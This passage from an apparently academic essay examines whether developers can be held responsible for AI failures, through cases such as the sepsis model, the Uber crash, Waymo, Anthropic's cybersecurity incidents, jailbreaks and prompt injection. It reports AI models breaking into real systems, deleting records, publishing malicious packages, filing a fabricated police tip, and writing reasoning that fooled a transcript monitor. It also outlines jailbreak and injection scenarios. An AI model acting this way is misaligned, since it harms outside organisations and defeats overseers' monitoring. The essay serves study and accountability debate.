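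It can be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. To someone who reads whole messages, only the inputs have changed. But the filter responds only to the word "tablets", and the relation between that word and spam has changed too. In the test, 800 of the 810 messages containing the word were spam (99%), compared with 800 of 1,200 at the clinic (67%).

### Shortcuts and equal test scores

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like this a shortcut, because it does well on the usual tests but fails under other conditions. John Zech and colleagues found a medical example in 2018 when they trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could correctly identify an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time,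 so it could score well on detecting pneumonia partly by recognizing where the X-ray came from.

Zech and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave 0.86. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

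Even a developer who knows about shortcuts may be unable to tell from a test score whether her network uses one. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification in 2020. Many different models often fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and which one the developer gets depends on chance.

Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen showed how far such models can diverge in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

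The developer could not have learned from the standard test which model she had, but McCoy and colleagues found out with a second test that was easy to write. Underspecification excuses a developer, and so supports the responsibility gap argument, only if she had no good reason to run another test. Since 2020 it has been widely known that a single test score isn't enough.

### Estimating performance after a shift

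Models that are more accurate under familiar conditions are often more accurate after a shift too. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but those that had done best on the old ones generally still did best. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues found a similar, nearly linear relation for larger shifts, such as satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places.

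A developer can use such a line to forecast a new model's accuracy in use. If two earlier models scored 80% and 90% in testing and 60% and 75% in use, each extra point in testing came with about 1.5 extra points in use. A new model that scores 94% in testing should therefore score roughly 81% in use. Christina Baek and colleagues showed in 2022 that a developer may be able to estimate the line using only unlabeled data from the new conditions. Where the straight line holds, the rate at which two models agree with each other follows the same line, and the developer can measure agreement without knowing the correct answers.

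The method has failed in some important cases. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relation between test scores and performance on tissue images from a hospital the models had not seen. Models with similar test scores performed very differently on those images. No line could have separated McCoy's 100 models, because their test scores were nearly the same. The developer also needs some data from the new conditions to draw the line, so she cannot draw it for conditions nobody has encountered yet.

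No method that uses only inputs can work for every shift. If criminals copy the clinic's message about test results word for word, the filter's inputs may look the same as before even though the right answers have changed. This is a limit in principle, but it also applies to the nurse who reads the mailbox.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent evaluation of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven out of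 eight alerts were false.

Different definitions of sepsis and its onset probably explain part of the gap between the two AUCs. The COVID-19 pandemic is a clearer case of shift. In a second study, Wong and colleagues found that the model's daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

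Epic's model added up weighted facts about the patient. It was not a deep network, and an engineer could have read every weight. It still failed in a new setting, so this kind of failure does not require depth or opacity.

Medical researchers had known for decades that prediction models tend to do worse at hospitals that did not supply their data, and the standard remedy was to test a model on the new hospital's own records. Nobody could have predicted which patients the model would miss, but Epic could have published results from outside hospitals. Before relying on the alerts, any hospital with enough past records could have tested the model as Michigan did. Few people could have foreseen in detail how the pandemic would affect the scores, but a hospital that counted its alerts would have noticed the effect within days.

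### The 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

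A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is unusual enough to confuse an image classifier, but the rest of the failure came from design decisions by Uber's engineers. They had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. They had also programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking hard at false alarms. Uber had disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

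The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including poor supervision of its drivers, and Arizona's lack of oversight. Uber had recently gone from two people in each test car to one. Everyone knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, and researchers had known for decades that people who monitor automation stop paying attention. Uber could therefore foresee this kind of harm, and several parties could have prevented the crash without understanding any network better.

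### Waymo's freeway withdrawals

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies heavily on deep networks and has a far better safety record. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found a reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* also shows that an average can hide large differences between cities. For crashes of all kinds, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

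In April 2026, Waymo's cars began driving past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that a company safety committee reviewed six such incidents in late April and met again in May after seven more. Waymo then restricted freeway driving, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), Waymo began installing new software on June 16 that was meant to detect closed construction zones and keep the cars out of them.

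Waymo later resumed freeway service. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, citing recurring entries into construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

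Waymo's safety record is consistent with the department's finding, because a low average rate of harm can include a high rate under particular conditions. The company's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its statistics count only crashes, so they omit a car that drives through a work zone and hits nobody. Even if ten of these incidents had ended in injury crashes, the overall reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%.

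The three cars at Burlingame also show why a fleet's errors may not be independent. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place, whereas if one careless human driver misses a closure, the next driver has a separate chance of noticing it.

In early April, Waymo might have argued that nobody had expected this kind of failure, though roadworks are common and its cars had been driving on freeways with staff aboard for years. It could not argue this in November, because it knew that its software had trouble with closures and had already tried once to fix it, even if nobody could have predicted which three cars would be involved or on what date. To excuse the November incidents, Waymo would have to show it had good evidence that the fix worked. It could have kept its cars off freeways for longer. Many of the spring closures were planned in advance, as Insurance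 Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) notes, so better use of road agencies' schedules might also have helped.

The state could have demanded proof before the service resumed, as it does now. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction.

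### Claude on real computer systems

AI companies use exercises to test how well their models can break into computers. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to obtain a secret piece of text, the "flag", from another machine. Irregular, an outside firm, built a set of these exercises for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and that neither company knew about the connection.

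In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases between January and July:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Over four runs, it obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data, and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. It was available for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database.
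- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system. It stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic searched for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A search of 141,006 test runs found the first three cases but left out some transcripts, so the January case was not discovered until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

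#### Was it the set-up or the model?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It said Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and found two faults in the models' behavior. The models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

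The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet made it give up the original plan every time.

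Distribution shift may explain part of this. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulations, where a reckless action does no damage however realistic the surroundings look. Anthropic suspects that its models may therefore tend to conclude that they are in a simulation when they are unsure. If so, behavior that had been harmless in realistic simulations became harmful when the models reached the internet, where the surroundings were real. However, Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It also considers recklessness a fault even in a simulation, because a model may not be able to tell whether it is in one.

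#### What Anthropic could have known

Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in earlier models. But its pre-release tests did not reveal how severe they could be, because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates probably overstate how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behavior and the models were right that it was a simulation.

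By contrast, the first search had found only six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two figures are compatible because the behavior was rare across all the exercises but common in one designed to bring it out. A developer would probably not see the behavior in 1,000 typical runs, but might see it within the first few runs if she guessed the right conditions.

One training decision bears on culpability. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without them. It left them out of the second because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the exercises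 a mistake. Given the evidence Anthropic had, the choice does not look reckless, but the company knew what the exercises were for and accepted a small warning sign to get a more usable model.

The failure to isolate the tests is harder to excuse. Anyone who has a model practice breaking into computer systems should check that it cannot reach real ones, whatever they believe about the model. According to Anthropic, testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, as could clear instructions about which systems were off limits. Irregular could have taken some of these precautions too. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is close to the voluntary acceptance of responsibility that Lang and colleagues recommend.

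Isolation would not have been enough in every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

#### The actions disclosed in October

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude on real websites. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, in tests and while employees were using it. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model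 claimed to remember seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic judged these actions less severe than the earlier break-ins, but a false tip can still waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. It would have been hard to predict that a model would invent a witness to a murder, but much easier to predict that an agent with a live connection would fill in forms it shouldn't, since filling in forms is a large part of what people use such agents for. The connection was not the result of a misconfiguration, so Anthropic had more control here than in the break-ins. It has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. It could have done so earlier, though the tests would have been less realistic.

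### Reading incident reports

These cases are not a fair sample of how AI systems behave, because people write reports when something goes wrong. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The cars had probably driven more than 100 million miles in that time, and many of the crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers, though they sound alarming when read one after another.

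Incident reports also miss failures that nobody notices. A sepsis alert that never comes leaves no obvious trace, and Claude's victims did not know that anything had happened. The reports therefore can't establish whether harm is common or rare unless somebody also knows how many times the systems were used and has checked those uses for failures.

Hindsight can also distort judgments about what people could have foreseen. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict and told some of them that it had ended in a particular way. Those people rated that ending as more foreseeable from the account than people who had not heard it did, even when the ending was false. Investigators who know that a woman was crossing the road, or that a test machine was online, can make the same error.

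Documents written before the harm are better evidence than later opinions about what a company should have expected. The dates of Waymo's committee meetings show that it knew of 13 incidents by May. No comparable record shows that Anthropic knew about the open connection before July, so the case against it depends on what it should have checked.

### Monitoring after release

A developer who could not foresee a failure can often detect it soon after it starts. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients a day, and its sepsis model normally flags 9% of them. It should expect nine alerts a day, with a standard deviation of

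√(100 × 0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 2.9

If the share rises to 21%, as it did in the pandemic, there will be about 21 alerts, more than four standard deviations above normal. Someone counting alerts could notice the change in a day, without knowing which are false. Noticing that the model is missing cases takes longer, because the hospital has to wait for doctors to diagnose them.

Monitoring also finds faults introduced by new software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, concerns Waymo software in use from August 20 to November 5, 2025. On September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the event about a month after the software's release. Because each new version can introduce faults, monitoring has to continue as long as the software is updated.

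Monitoring partly restores foresight and control. After the first failures, the developer knows what kind of harm to expect and can estimate how often it will happen. She can then repair the system, restrict it or switch it off, as Michigan did with the sepsis alerts. These steps come too late for anyone the first failures harmed, but sometimes those failures are only near misses. Waymo was fortunate to learn of its cars' early mistakes in construction zones before anybody was hurt.

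Automated monitors can fail as well. After the break-ins, Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught them. New monitors that stop a run in progress reliably caught the behavior. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

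Someone also has to review the records in time. Anthropic had the transcript of the January break-in for about seven months before anyone there discovered what it contained.

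## Jailbreaks and the limits of developers' control

Many users try to make language models misbehave and search for the worst input they can find, whereas nobody was trying to make Uber's car or Epic's sepsis model fail. A developer can therefore learn little from her model's average failure rate about how often these users will succeed.

### From altered pictures to jailbreaks

An adversarial input is one designed to make a model make a mistake. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich by changing the photograph so slightly that people could not see the difference. Other networks often misclassified the altered images too, including some trained on different images.

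Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered a simple explanation a year later. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of size m and adds up the results. If someone raises or lowers every value by ε at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score moves by about εm√n. If they choose the changes so that each one moves the score in the same direction, it moves by εmn, which is √n times as far. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the chosen changes move the score almost 390 times as far as the random ones.

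This explanation also works for a plain weighted sum, so a classifier can be vulnerable without being deep. In the early 2000s, spammers were already disguising their messages to get past word-counting filters.

Repairs have been partial and have had drawbacks. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network on altered pictures. Its accuracy under attack rose from about 4% to 46%, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95% to 87%. Many other defenses failed once somebody attacked them properly. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defenses and got around six completely and one partly.

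Jailbreaks are the corresponding problem for language models. Users began to share them within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Three years later, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A defense's success against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who can change his approach.

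### Why the ability survives the refusal

To teach a model to refuse, a developer shows it harmful requests and adjusts its parameters until refusals become the likely response. This changes how the model tends to respond to similar requests, but it need not erase the chemistry or programming the model learned earlier, much of which the model needs for harmless answers. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that developers train models on far more kinds of text than they cover in safety training. A model may therefore be able to follow a kind of request it never learned to refuse.

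OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's researchers found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different forbidden requests. They tested it on a set of cybersecurity tasks with the blocking software turned off. The model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

Developers therefore add classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic released one model in June 2026 under two names. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available to a small number of trusted organizations. Fable 5 is available to the public, and its classifiers pass suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, but Anthropic found that Fable 5 did only about as well as Opus 4.8. Fable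 5 has these skills, and its classifiers keep most users from using them. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed an early jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's own refusals does not disable the classifiers.

### Trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large trials in early 2025. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded prototype of Claude answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

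The team then built a more tolerant version of the classifiers and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed by 24%. When Anthropic put this version online for a week, 339 people attacked it for about 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

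In January 2026 Anthropic reported that newer classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. For a service with 100 million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 50,000 wrong refusals, compared with 380,000 under the earlier classifiers. Testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours.

Fable 5 needed stricter protection because the model behind it was more dangerous. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak, and that the share of diverted requests is below 5%. That ceiling is a hundred times the earlier 0.05%, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

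Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same things, so the bypass had not unlocked the model's most dangerous abilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer wrong refusals than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

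The developer has to balance two kinds of error, refusing harmless questions and answering dangerous ones, as the clinic did when it set its spam filter's threshold. OpenAI moved the other way in biology, toward fewer refusals. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless questions in one test, compared with 8.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But it gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most dangerous questions, up from 4.2%.

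### What outside testers have found

The UK's AI Security Institute is in a better position to judge safeguards than the companies that build them, which have an interest in reporting that they work. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that finding them was getting harder. For biological misuse, an expert needed about 40 times as long to break one leading system as to break another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives the times as ten minutes for the earlier system and seven hours for the later one.

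The models' growing intelligence explains little of this improvement. Davies found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Protection also varied within a single system because developers had concentrated on the worst dangers. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

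The institute's more recent work on GPT-5.6 fits the same pattern. In every round of testing before the July 2026 release, its experts found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see at once how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

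Later that month the research group FAR.AI compared four models under identical conditions. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, and estimated that finding one with the same software would cost more than $14,000.

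FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with the institute's, because FAR.AI's software automatically combined known techniques, whereas the institute's experts could see inside the defenses and adapt to them. FAR.AI concludes that security is now "a choice, not a limit of technology." That seems right for Grok 4.5, because some of the jailbreaks that worked came from public forums and other developers already had defenses against them. But the conclusion is too strong for GPT-5.6, because the institute's experts still broke it even though it was one of the best-defended models anyone had tested.

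### How much control remains

Wolf and colleagues' theorem, that under certain assumptions some prompt will always work, does not say what an attack has to cost. Many serious attacks take dozens or hundreds of steps, and a developer can make each one harder. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitors caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. If every step had an independent 19.4% chance of getting past them, the chance of ten successes in a row would be

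0.194^10 ≈ 0.00000008

or about one in 13 million. A patient attacker would retry each step until it worked. He would then need about 50 attempts on average, of which the monitors would block about 40. OpenAI reviews accounts that set off its monitors too often, and may restrict or ban them. A universal jailbreak is so valuable to an attacker because it breaks the assumption of independence and lets every step through.

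A developer can also decide who gets access. OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive biological and cybersecurity abilities for users whose identity and work it has checked. A trusted user could still misuse these abilities, but the company would know whom to hold to account.

Developers can go further and withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, after the Amazon report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, after the government lifted its order. Anthropic did not choose to withdraw the models, but it was able to cut off all their users at once.

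A developer can also decline to release a model. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him explaining that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

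The company could not control the new models' outputs as well as it wanted to, but it still controlled whether the public could use them, even if its motives were partly commercial. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A chief executive who believes this can hardly say after a disaster that his company had no control.

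But each developer controls only its own models. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 next, so a company may hold back a model without preventing the crime. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by measuring how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but today it would get the lowest rating because every scanner can find Log4Shell.

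A developer who pleads that the attacker would have succeeded without her has a poor excuse. Similarly, a pharmacist who sells poison to a man he suspects of planning a murder cannot defend himself by saying that a less careful shop across the street would have sold it to him. Influence is enough to meet the control condition, and the pharmacist could at least have refused to contribute to the murder.

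### Models that nobody can recall

A developer who releases an "open-weight" model, whose parameters anyone can download, gives up most of these forms of control. She cannot ban users, correct faults in copies that other people hold, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Happe and colleagues note that people can also remove the safeguards from their own copies.

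Open-weight models also limit what developers of closed models can achieve with safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays about this size, the safeguards on a closed model will keep a given ability from criminals for perhaps half a year, which may still give defenders time to repair their systems.

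There are good reasons to publish a model's parameters. One is that safeguards that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers will sometimes block defenders. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with a Claude model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. According to Happe and colleagues, Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model instead.

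A developer who publishes a model's parameters still bears responsibility for what follows. She exercises nearly all of her control before and at release, when she decides what to leave out of the training data, how long to test, and whether to publish. She should therefore be more cautious than a developer who can correct mistakes later.

### A culprit and an innocent user

When a criminal jailbreaks a model to write ransomware, he knows what he is doing and could have refrained. He therefore meets both conditions for responsibility, so there is no responsibility gap, even if the police never identify him. The developer may be responsible as well, since blaming one person does not clear another. Courts have their own rules about when a later wrongdoer's act relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

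Planted instructions are a harder case. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens. Developers train it to follow only the request, but it sometimes follows instructions in the material too. An attacker can hide a command in a web page or an email that somebody's AI assistant may later read. Simon Willison named this problem "prompt injection" in September 2022. In 2025 the company Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft's Copilot disclose confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

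Suppose the clinic replaces its spam filter with an agent that reads and answers the mail. The nurse asks for a summary of the morning's messages, one of which contains a hidden command to forward the patients' records to a stranger. The agent forwards them. The nurse gave a sensible instruction and could not have seen the command. Happe and colleagues suggest that a person who delegates a task to an agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions, but they assume that the tool contains no hidden malicious instructions. It seems natural to extend this exception to instructions hidden in the mail, which would excuse the nurse. The stranger is still to blame, so again there is no responsibility gap. But he may be out of reach, and the patients will ask why an agent that reads strangers' mail could send out their records.

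Now suppose no stranger is involved. A software supplier emails the clinic a manual that includes the sentence "Delete all earlier records before you continue," meant for the engineer who will install an update. When the nurse asks the agent for a summary, it treats the sentence as a command and deletes the patients' records. Neither the supplier nor the nurse did anything unusual, so neither is to blame, and this looks more like a responsibility gap than any jailbreak does.

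The developer and the clinic's managers can hardly call the deletion unforeseeable, because it has been public knowledge since 2022 that models can confuse the material they read with instructions. Even without fixing this problem, they could have required a person's approval before the agent deleted records. OpenAI trains its models to ask for confirmation before risky actions, and in its tests GPT-5.6 Sol met the standard 98% of the time for financial transactions and 93% in general. Enforcing the approval requirement in ordinary software would be more reliable, because the software works the same way whatever the agent has read. If the managers installed such a safeguard and the nurse approved the deletion by mistake, the loss may be the kind of accident that clinics had before they used agents.

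Happe and colleagues describe a case in which the excuse is better. A toolmaker builds an agent for testing computer security, with the best safeguards available. A user later connects it to a newer model, which gets around them. Happe and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the new model's ability or how it evaded the safeguards, and they conclude that there is little basis for blaming the toolmaker. The conclusion follows only with that assumption, which is hard to believe of any toolmaker who remembers the jump in such models' abilities in late 2025.

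### Known in advance

Developers admit before release that their safeguards will sometimes fail. OpenAI considers universal jailbreaks likely for any model, and Anthropic thinks that making a model fully resistant is probably impossible. Developers cannot predict which prompt will work or who will find it. But the trials and Wolf and colleagues' theorem both show that their control is incomplete, so they can hardly claim not to have known that jailbreaks were possible.

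A defender of the responsibility gap could reply that failing one condition for responsibility is enough, so a developer who cannot control her model's outputs is excused however much she knows. But as Lang and colleagues noted, lack of control excuses only people who are not at fault for it. A man who drives a car knowing that its brakes are weak is not excused because he was unable to stop. He had control when he decided to drive, just as the developer did when she decided to release the model. She can be excused for that decision only if she had good reason to think the remaining risk was small.

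A developer might know that people will get past her safeguards but reasonably believe that the model has little dangerous ability for them to unlock, and be wrong. Suppose her tests indicated that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, and a jailbreak later brought out an ability that the tests had missed.

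## Experiments in reading networks and auditing them for hidden behavior

A developer who could read what her model had learned could discover a dangerous ability without finding a prompt that triggers it. Interpretability researchers are trying to make this possible, and if they succeed, the opacity premise will no longer be true. So far they can partly explain some outputs of large models, but they are much less able to predict what a model will do.

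### Finding features

When a network processes an input, the neurons in each layer produce a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret one at a time because a single activation often rises in response to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

Suppose one layer of a spam filter produces only two numbers but must represent three topics. It could use (1, 0) for medicine, (−0.5, 0.87) for money and (−0.5, −0.87) for family. A message about family changes both numbers, and neither number stands for family alone. But if most messages are each about only one topic, a plot of the activations from thousands of messages will show three lines leading out from the center. Researchers call the direction of each line a feature.

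Real layers produce thousands of numbers, which nobody can plot. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions. It approximates each list of activations h by a sum

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is the direction of one feature and each f, which is never negative, measures how active that feature is. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

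The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes having many features active at once, so only a few features describe any one input. The researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature accordingly, for example as "Texas".

### Tracing one answer

Features explain an output only if somebody can show how they combine to produce it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their tool was a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features, which imitates the calculations inside the layers and does not merely describe the activations. In their simplest example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They then proceeded in three steps:

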